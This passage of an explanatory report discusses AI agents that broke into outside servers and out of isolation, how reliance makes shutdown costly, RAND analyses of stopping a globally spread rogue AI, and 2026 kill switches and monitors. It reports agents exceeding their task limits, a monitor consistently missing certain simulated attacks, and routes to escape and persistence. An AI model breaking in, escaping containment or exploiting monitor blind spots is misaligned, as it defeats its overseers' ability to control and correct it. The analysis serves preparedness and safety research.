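News reports often said that these agents had "gone rogue". Moody calls this an unhelpful way of treating software as a person, which makes good headlines but tends to obscure what happened. He concedes, though, that some of the agents' behaviour is hard to describe in any other terms. Higgins objects that the word excuses the companies, since the agents do not appear to have been forbidden to enter outside servers. *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026), by a technology law scholar in Homeland Security Newswire, similarly argues that "rogue" suggests the companies could have done little, whereas software with a fixed goal and no stated limits will predictably try everything.

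The objection fits Anthropic's incidents well, because the prompts did not say which systems were off limits and somebody had left the internet connection open. It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, and METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI is still just as responsible for the agents, but better instructions alone might not have prevented the attack.

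Suspicion of a hidden AI can also cause false alarms, which waste time and damage credibility. In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated an unnamed contact's theory that a superintelligence could be to blame, although he was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports more ordinary explanations, including a router installation and a software bug, and no evidence of malicious AI.

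Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, keeps the word but divides it into four types:

- Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to somebody else's system.
- Breaking out means leaving the environment that was supposed to contain the AI.
- Full escape means, roughly, that the AI gets beyond its developer's control altogether.
- Insider infiltration means that it works against an organisation from within.

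On 9 October, Sourbut counted only the first two as having happened and called the others hypothetical but "perhaps nearby". The attack on Hugging Face was both a break-out and a break-in. Anthropic's incidents were break-ins through access that people had left open, and the company says Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three it reported in July.

In a retrospective that Moody quotes, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, predicts that within six months leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. This is a personal forecast, and it is more about what agents could do than what they would do. But the company's own computers would be a good place to hide, because heavy use of them is normal.

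Anthropic could reconstruct a break-in from January because the model had run under Anthropic's own testing system, which kept the transcript. A model that had fully escaped and was running on stolen computers would leave its developer no such record. Investigators would have to work from network traffic, computing load, electricity bills and whatever logs the computers' owners had not yet deleted.

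## What happened when people switched off systems they relied on

Finding a dangerous machine achieves nothing if nobody is willing to switch it off. Few people would defend the malware on a television box, but a hospital would object strongly to losing its email. The email system doesn't have to intend to be protected, or be able to hide or copy itself. It doesn't even have to work well, as long as losing it would be worse than keeping it.

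### From Butler to "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, appeared in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. Writing as "Cellarius", Butler proposed that machines were evolving much as animals had, but through usefulness to people instead of natural selection. He called for the destruction of every machine because every day more people spent their lives tending them. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, that proved that "the mischief is already done" and that people had become servants.

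Butler thought the dependence was mutual. Machines needed people to feed, repair and build them, so he expected them to treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs. Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Butler later included the piece in his 1872 novel *Erewhon* as "Book of the Machines". The people in the novel have scrapped every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cut-off they negotiated.

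Butler's inference is hasty, because "impossible" may only mean too expensive at present, and the cost can fall if somebody builds a replacement. Even people who can't give up machines altogether can scrap any particular one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to AI, one that doesn't require the AI to scheme. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, those reasons weaken. Competition also pushes firms and governments to hand more over to AI, since those that insist on human control may lose to rivals that don't.

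Two of the effects they describe matter for switching AI off. People stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, so the human fallback starts disappearing before AI has fully replaced it. And a state that depends on taxes from AI profits would lose its own income by shutting the AI down. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to an oil-rich one that can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Reliance could therefore make stopping AI more expensive and weaken the people who most want to stop it.

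This forecast depends on AI outperforming people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people might still do enough of the work to keep their influence.

### When it is worth stopping

A simple rule is to stop a system when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the cost of stopping. If p is the chance of a disaster, H is the harm it would do and C is the cost of stopping, then people should stop when

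p × H > C

or, put another way, when p is greater than C/H. The cost includes everything people lose by doing without the system.

Suppose an AI plans the delivery of medicines to a country's hospitals, and a disaster would do $100 billion of harm. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Stage | Cost of stopping | Highest risk worth tolerating |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in a few hospitals | $100 million | 0.1% |
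| Most hospitals use it, but staff remember the old method | $5 billion | 5% |
| All hospitals use it, and nobody remembers the old method | $40 billion | 40% |

If engineers discover a 10% risk of disaster, the hospitals should stop at either of the first two stages but carry on at the last. Nobody is more reckless by then, but stopping has become worse than a 10% chance of disaster.

If the hospitals kept a tested manual backup that cut the cost of stopping the system from $40 billion to $4 billion, the highest tolerable risk would fall to 4%. They would then stop it, at a cost of $4 billion, rather than accept an expected loss of $10 billion.

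Reliance doesn't always raise the tolerable risk, because a system that runs more hospitals can also do more harm. If C and H both double, their ratio stays the same, and so does the tolerable risk. The rule also assumes that stopping the system removes all of the risk. If someone else has a stolen copy, shutting down the official one might remove only half of the risk, in which case the tolerable risk would double.

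Whoever decides whether to stop the AI may also stand to lose a different amount from everyone else. Suppose that at the middle stage, the company running the AI would lose $1 billion by stopping it and at most $5 billion in a disaster, because that would bankrupt the company. The company would do best to keep the AI running until the risk of disaster reached 20%, although the public would want it stopped at 5%.

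*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay about OpenAI's attempt to replace its chief executive in 2023, describes the same imbalance. Shareholders, employees and customers would know exactly what they would lose in a shutdown, while everyone else would avoid a disaster whose likelihood and nature were unknown. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, then took him back within days under pressure from staff and investors. The essay predicts that an attempt to switch off a valuable AI would meet similar resistance. A reader replied that the pressure built up only because the board never gave a good reason, and that a shutdown with a real reason would work. The board did explain itself badly, according to the essay, so the episode is consistent with both views.

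The essay also warns that, although there is usually a case for waiting for one more test or a clearer result, each delay makes stopping more disruptive if reliance is growing.

### What a day without a service costs

Accidental outages show roughly what C is for a short stop. They say nothing about willingness, since nobody chose them.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

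On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's northern Virginia data centres disrupted its cloud for about 15 hours. Customers could use another region as a substitute if they had prepared their software to run there, but many hadn't.

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 affected email most. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect that appeared when several ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

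| Outage | Duration | Estimated insured losses |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes until withdrawal, then days of repairs | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | About 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Almost 24 hours | Under $100 million to $700 million |

The CrowdStrike estimate comes from CyberCube, a company that analyses cyber risk, and was reported in Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída* (2026). CyberCube also produced the Amazon range. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) collects several firms' estimates for the Microsoft outage. CyberCube's was the lowest and the insurance broker Acrisure's was the highest.

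Insured losses are only part of the total. The Anderson Economic Group put the full cost of the Microsoft outage at about $7 billion, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). That is about $16 for each of some 430 million users, but some people were affected much more seriously. British hospitals cancelled some operations, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals.

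For most people, though, older tools did part of the job. Some hospital staff used paper records. Police forces asked people to telephone, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Teams chats and meetings mostly kept working. Air India rerouted its email and kept flying, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026).

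Waiting was another substitute. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft doubled the time its system would keep trying to deliver a message, from 24 to 48 hours, and found no permanently lost business messages. Much of the work therefore happened a day late. Andrea DeField, a lawyer quoted by Infobae, asked whether companies had lost income or only delayed it. A six-month stop would cost much more than 180 one-day stops if customers gave up waiting, or much less if they found something better.

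Restarting a system can prolong the disruption caused by stopping it. As Microsoft's servers came back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them and they failed again. Engineers had to take each one out of service, restart it, fix it, restart it again and return it to use. Operators have good reason to hesitate before shutting a system down if they fear that a ten-minute stop could last a day.

Switching quickly to a substitute avoids most of the cost of an outage. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites an estimate that a high-impact outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. The estimate comes from New Relic, which sells monitoring software. At that rate, a 24-hour outage costs about $44 million, but a company that switched after an hour would lose less than $2 million, plus the cost of the substitute. Keeping a substitute ready all year also costs money,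 which is why many companies don't do it.

### Stopping American air traffic on purpose

The day after Microsoft's outage began, at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airports across the country to hold departures because a fault in its communications network was interrupting the data that air traffic controllers use. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, some 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and controllers guided them to land using the radio and radar that still worked.

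A botched router installation in Arkansas grounded flights nationwide until 8:15 p.m. The disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers and contributed to over 18,000 cancellations in three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

The FAA ordered this stop quickly even though it was expensive. The agency doesn't sell tickets, and its job is to prevent crashes. The disruption and the risk fell on much the same people, since the passengers who lost an evening would have been on the planes. The FAA could also let critical military, police and emergency flights continue.

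*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* recommends something similar for AI: an independent body with the power to shut a system down, clear criteria for shutdown, and rehearsals. But a ground stop is easier to judge than most AI shutdowns would be, because controllers know what happens when they can't see aircraft, while engineers may disagree about whether an AI is dangerous.

### AI models that companies and governments withdrew

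A company can easily withdraw an AI model while few people need it. In 2016 Microsoft switched off Tay, an experimental chatbot, 16 hours after its release, because Twitter users had taught it to write offensive messages. A week later Microsoft turned it back on by accident, and soon took it offline again.

Claude Fable 5, a more important product from Anthropic, was suspended for about 18 days in 2026. Customers could use rival companies' models in the meantime. Switching models limits the loss but doesn't remove it, because instructions written for one model may work badly on another, and a business has to test the replacement before using it for anything important.

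In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies had to stop at once, but the Defense Department and some others had six months to phase it out. OpenAI agreed to supply the military almost immediately, so the military had a substitute from the start and six months to move to it.

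A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March, so the case doesn't clearly show whether the agencies could have met the deadline. The government was also objecting to the supplier's terms, not responding to a dangerous machine. If it had believed Claude was about to cause a disaster, it might have accepted a much faster and more disruptive switch.

OpenAI stopped work on its models several times in 2026, after its agents broke into other organisations' computers. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training of its latest models again and said it would resume only with further safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits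 in internal tests.

These decisions probably delayed OpenAI considerably. But no customer had built a business on GPT-6.1 Astra, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was already on sale.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from its ChatGPT service. Many users protested, even though the new model was better on most tests and available in the same app. Some preferred GPT-4o for practical reasons, such as the way it wrote, but others described losing a friend or a partner. Within about a day OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and it did so soon afterwards.

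Emotional attachment is a separate form of dependence. A company that loses its translation software wants a replacement, but a person who misses a particular AI companion doesn't want a different one, even if it is more capable. Kulveit and colleagues expect relationships with AI companions to spread, since an AI can supply patience and affection that people struggle to find elsewhere.

Users' attachment to a model may also make it harder to correct a trait that worries its developer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users too much. Users who liked the model's warmth might have resisted a correction that other people thought necessary.

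The protection didn't last in this case. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its own count, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Most people had switched during the six months when both models were available, and the rest were too few to change the decision. A company might find it harder to withdraw a companion that a large share of its customers loved, especially if they were also voters and the government had to approve the withdrawal.

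### Robotaxis

In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about six metres along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

The driverless taxi service never returned. General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company that ran it. Passengers lost much less because they could call an ordinary taxi. The regulator that stopped the cars would not have to pay for the failed investment, and few residents depended on the service.

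Waymo suspended its robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025 after a power cut knocked out traffic lights and many of the cars stopped in the road. Service resumed the next day. People again had other ways to travel, although the stationary cars added to the traffic jams. Switching off a robot can therefore create a new problem if nobody can move it out of the way.

A self-driving fleet that provided most of a city's ambulances, buses and food deliveries would be much harder to suspend. Replacing it would take thousands of trained drivers and vehicles they could drive, and the city would have to find both before its shops and hospitals ran short.

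### One model, one supplier, or AI as such

Reliance was broader in some of these cases than in others. Somebody who relies on one model can often switch to another from the same company. Replacing a supplier also means changing contracts, security approvals and software. If somebody relies on AI in general and all of it has to stop, only people or older software can take over.

| Withdrawal | Reliance | Substitute | What it saved |
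|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026 | One model | GPT-5 and its successors | Nearly everything for most users, little for those attached to GPT-4o |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | One model | Rival models | Probably most of the loss, after some testing |
| Claude in US agencies, 2026 | One supplier | OpenAI and others | Much of the loss, given months to switch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | None outside OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Customers lost nothing they already had |
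| Cruise, 2023 | One supplier | Taxis and private cars | Nearly everything for passengers |

*The last column is a judgement, since nobody measured these savings.*

None of the withdrawals tested reliance on AI itself. The Microsoft outage gives a rough idea of what losing a basic tool might be like, but it affected email and lasted less than a day. The hospitals that coped still had paper and staff who knew how to keep records on it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people stop learning skills they expect to lose to AI, that kind of fallback will become rarer.

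Substitutes can also hide how much a company depends on AI. Every time a company replaces one model with another, it shows that it can do without the first, but it still relies on AI as much as before, or more. In 2026, customers could have switched from Anthropic to OpenAI, or the other way, and kept using AI for all the same work.

The substitute may also be under suspicion when people need it. OpenAI and Anthropic each found in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside computers. If investigators discovered a serious flaw in the way both companies train their models, a customer with contracts at both would have no safe alternative. Suppose shutting down either supplier alone would cost the economy $1 billion, because customers would move to the other, but shutting down both would cost $200 billion. Having a second supplier would then limit the cost only if the fault were confined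 to one company's model. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* recommends avoiding reliance on a single design for this reason, and keeping AI that might need shutting down out of critical systems.

Two suppliers can also share a weakness that has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft's outage caused errors in the tools that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's models read customers' Microsoft email and calendars, so a company that switched from one model to the other that day would have had the same problem.

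### Would companies stop something people really needed?

The events of 2026 count against the claim that commercial pressure makes AI unstoppable. OpenAI delayed its own models while competitors were releasing theirs, and Fable 5 went off the market for more than two weeks. Both happened even though C in the decision rule was well above zero.

But C was far lower than it could become. OpenAI's pauses mainly affected models that the public had never used, and Fable 5 was unavailable only briefly. Almost no customers were left without an alternative, and they would have protested the most. Published cases also give too favourable a picture, because companies often announce pauses but usually don't disclose that they considered one and decided against it.

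By contrast, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it, even though a better model was available and most users lost little. But OpenAI had no safety emergency to justify the removal, and might have kept the model offline longer if it had.

The FAA's ground stop is better evidence that people will accept major disruption for safety, but it lasted less than five hours. Nobody has yet spent months without an AI that hospitals, banks and government offices all needed, with nothing comparable to replace it. Shutting down much of the internet to stop an AI would be even more disruptive, since it would also cut off people who had never used the AI.

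Organizations can measure part of their reliance on AI before an emergency. A hospital or bank could switch off its AI for an afternoon, with staff ready to turn it back on, and record which work stopped, which slowed down and who still knew how to do it by hand. It would learn less about a shutdown lasting months, but it would find the jobs that nobody could do without the AI.

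## Studies and exercises on stopping an AI spread across many computers

Nobody has yet had to stop an AI that had spread around the world, so research on how to do it consists of analysis, role-play and expert judgement. This research can show which methods look hopeless, but it can't show that any method would succeed.

The most direct analysis is Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025). Vermeer imagines an AI that has spread across the globe, or soon will, threatens people on a catastrophic scale and can keep running without human maintenance. He considers only responses that could work worldwide and that the United States could launch alone at short notice. This excludes negotiation and local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks both would probably be important in practice. He bases his analysis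 on published engineering studies and ran no new tests.

### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes in space can send out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The aim of such an attack would be to wreck the computers, telephone networks and power supplies that the AI uses.

The pulse's field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. A conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy some small components, and longer wires pick up more. Bigger warheads barely strengthen the field, because it levels off near that peak.

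The effect on real equipment is very uncertain, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out what a pulse would do without setting one off. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, so the same conductor would pick up only 50 volts. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but still a useful amount, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the large computing sites that would be the main targets may be especially well shielded.

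Coverage is another problem. One explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them receive more than 75% of the peak field. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes.

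The pulse could severely damage power grids, and people would lose the electricity, computers and telephones they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI. Shielded robots might keep working, and the AI might restore itself from backups. Many stored copies of the weights would probably survive, because an unplugged drive has no long wires to pick up the pulse. The pulse would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and they might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that if authorities knew where the AI was running, they would do better to cut the power there.

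### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself further and keep existing copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

The first method uses routing. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks that announce to one another the addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control almost all these providers at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems might also reverse the change automatically.

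Another possibility is to shut down the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more manageable option. Most lookups would keep working for about a day because other computers keep temporary copies of the records. The greater difficulty is that a capable AI could store the numerical addresses and do without the names, which exist for people's convenience.

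Finally, people could physically disconnect the internet's cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer calls complete disconnection physically impossible to achieve quickly enough to be useful, since satellites, private links and connections within countries would remain.

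All three would also interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run power and water plants, without removing any copies of the AI.

In the birth–death model, an internet shutdown lowers b, the rate at which copies make new ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that it cuts b from 1.25 to 0.25 a month while defenders keep removing copies at a rate of d = 1. A thousand copies would shrink to an average of one in about nine months, which is a very long time to go without the internet. But Vermeer points out that defenders would also have to coordinate the removal without the internet. If d fell to 0.2 as a result, the AI would still spread, though slowly.

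### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's third option is to release one of two kinds of specialised AI against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies.

Both would have to break into computers and keep running there, which Vermeer assumes is feasible because the rogue AI would presumably have done it already. The vermin would also have to keep changing faster than the rogue AI could learn to remove them. Ideally they would have an off switch for use after the crisis, but Vermeer treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find it. Without one, defeating the rogue AI could still leave computers around the world infested with another self-copying program.

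A hunter/killer AI may need a lot of independence to beat an adaptable opponent, and the more independence it has, the harder it is for people to control. Vermeer suspects that it may be impossible to make one that is both capable enough and controllable enough. However, its operators could give it entire data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into. He thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

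Police did remove Emotet from hijacked computers on a large scale, but Emotet could not change its own code to stop them.

Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and a pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because a hunter/killer AI needs a network to reach its targets. Once the internet was down, it could clean only the computers it was already on or could still reach locally.

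### Which machines could be everywhere?

Vermeer's scenario begins after an AI has spread around the world and become dangerous enough that a nuclear explosion is worth discussing as a way to stop it. At present, the machines that could spread most easily are the least capable of becoming that dangerous.

Small models best fit the assumption of global distribution, because people around the world have already downloaded many of them. In Anthropic's tests, however, small models could not reliably copy themselves from device to device.

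The owner of a large model can also run it around the world. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, points out that companies offer their leading models through the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, on a substantial share of the world's AI chips. But these copies are in known buildings, and the cloud companies can turn them off. The assumption becomes more realistic if the model has also reached data centres whose owners refuse to cooperate.

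A fleet of robots could be spread across the world, but it would not fit Vermeer's assumption that the AI can do without human maintainers, because laboratory robots still need people to supply their parts and energy. In a separate paper on the risks of capable robots, RAND recommends designing them for safety from the start, favouring specialised machines over general ones and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. Those measures would limit what a rogue AI could do with a robot, even if nobody could stop the AI.

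| Machine | Electromagnetic pulse | Internet shutdown | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Might damage exposed electronics, but not a well-shielded robot | Halts robots steered from far away, but not those with their program on board | Reaches only robots connected to a network |
| Large model | Building may shield the servers, though a grid failure could stop them once backup power ran out | Cuts the model off from most users, but leaves it running | Has relatively few sites to search |
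| Small model | Would have to cover most inhabited places | Slows its spread, but existing copies keep running | Has to search huge numbers of privately owned devices |

*These are judgements based on Vermeer's account of each option, not test results.*

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

A government would have to work out what was happening before it chose any of these options. Vermeer and three RAND colleagues explored this stage through role-play. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Players spent two hours acting as senior US national security officials advising the president.

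In the first half, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries suffer similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

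Current or former US government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four groups, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. The officials included former deputy secretaries as well as current civil servants and military officers.

In every run, the response depended on whom the players blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for further moves around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so blaming the wrong party could rule out the response that was needed.

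Waiting for certainty could also give the AI time to make more copies of itself. At Anthropic's estimated early rate of one doubling a day, a week's delay would multiply the number of copies by 128. At the slowest set-up time reported, the number would only roughly double in that week.

Players did find some actions that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of important infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. For much of the rest, they thought the government lacked what it needed:

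- a way to shut down selected robots, vehicles and control systems, together with the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad
- the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly and trace where it came from, which might require help from AI companies
- communications that the AI had not compromised
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- a channel to China for discussing a rogue AI
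- some means of counterattack, with suggestions ranging from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons

They also did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others objected that people could wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

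Many players said that an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Their view is weak evidence of how hard it would be, because the scenario's premise was that the AI was already everywhere. Nobody tested whether any of their proposals would work. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would argue over and what they would look for but not find. Its agreement with Vermeer's paper should not count for much, since he helped write both.

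### Off switches under construction in 2026

Companies are working on measures for an earlier stage, when the AI is still running on systems they control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes several.

OpenAI overhauled its emergency procedures after its agents attacked Hugging Face. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Making a pause the default makes the decision to stop much easier. OpenAI eventually wants to make shutdown automatic for severe cases.

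OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to make a difference, but the claim is about an incident the company had already studied, and the next one may look different.

Anthropic reported on 40 simulated attacks by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, each of which its monitoring had ten chances to catch. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If it had missed attacks at random half the time, almost none of the 40 would have escaped all ten checks. It therefore seems to consistently miss certain attacks, and checking the same behaviour again does little good. Evaluators at METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

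A second kind of off switch takes away an agent's credentials, the login details and permissions that let it use other systems. MuleSoft, a software business owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test.

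The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more far-reaching measure in 2024. AI chips would run only with a valid licence, so authorities could disable a chip by withholding its licence. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all the most advanced ones.

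| Measure | Copies it could stop | Copies it could not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Agents on OpenAI's own systems, if the monitor notices them | Copies running anywhere else |
| Revoking credentials | Agents that need accounts the operator controls | Copies with other accounts, or that need none |
| Licensed chips | Any copy that needs such a chip, even a stolen one | Copies on older chips, laptops or television boxes |

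Revoking an agent's credentials stops it from reading a company's email, for instance, but may leave the model itself running. A model that had set itself up on a hijacked laptop would lose access to the company's systems but continue to run on the laptop.

Licensed chips come closest to solving the problem of stolen large models, because a thief with the weights would still need permission to run them. The same control gives many data centres a shared weakness, so a mistake by the licensing authority, or an attack on it, might shut down hospitals' AI along with the rogue one.

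None of these measures erases weights that somebody else already holds. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that governments improve weight security. That would help with models whose developers keep the weights secret, but not with open-weight models.

### How hard would it really be?

Experts disagree about whether people could use such measures in time. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds. He meant AI far more capable than today's, perhaps billions of systems that think faster than people and outperform the best of them.

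On the decision to act, he said such an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against one another (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was out of control or a government or technology company was abusing its power. Another difficulty he raised is that anyone who gives up AI takes a risk if rivals keep using it (BetaKit, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*).

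The Robot Insurgency players struggled to identify their attacker even though the AI in the scenario said nothing. Their task would presumably have been harder if the AI had spread false explanations and given people reasons to protect it. The exercise therefore supports Christiano's point about confusion, but not his view that AI will soon be able to exploit confusion so well.

He also warned on Patel's podcast that if a company held back a powerful model for safety reasons, the model might leak or be stolen. Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026) is that if China stole the model, American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. In this case, a copy in a competitor's hands would prevent a shutdown even if it was neither hidden nor spreading.

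Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if companies rush ahead. These estimates are one well-informed person's judgement, and he says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports them.

Zvi, who shares much of Christiano's concern, suspects that many people do not believe a central step in Christiano's argument, that an incident like the one at Hugging Face could grow until nobody could recover from it. He lists several ways such an incident might end better: the AI might get the score it was pursuing and stop seeking further control, it might decide that the risks were too great, or people might notice while they could still fix the problem.

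In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that existing arguments that a malfunctioning AI would be hard to shut down need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of an existential catastrophe. This puts the burden of proof on people who predict such a catastrophe, but it does not show that a shutdown would work.

The practical limits on spreading make a stronger case for containment. Large models need scarce chips, small ones can do less, and defenders only have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. Defenders could also protect what a rogue AI might attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper's optimistic assessment of protecting critical infrastructure, even against a hostile superintelligence. If that protection worked, a few surviving copies would matter much less, and it would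 also help against deliberate attacks by criminals or hostile states using AI.

This case is convincing for the models researchers have tested so far. It is much weaker for the AI Christiano describes, which might find ways round each of those limits. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) allows for both possibilities by separating incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". For the second kind, it recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI has fewer ways to attack. This work has to be done before an incident. Vermeer likewise thinks that countries that had planned together beforehand could use faster local and national responses that his paper ruled out.

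In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a narrower forecast that can be checked by September 2027. He predicted a persistent AI botnet within 6 to 12 months. If one appears, it will show that an AI can keep running on other people's computers for some time, but not that nobody can contain it. The Mozi botnet has persisted for years without most people noticing it.
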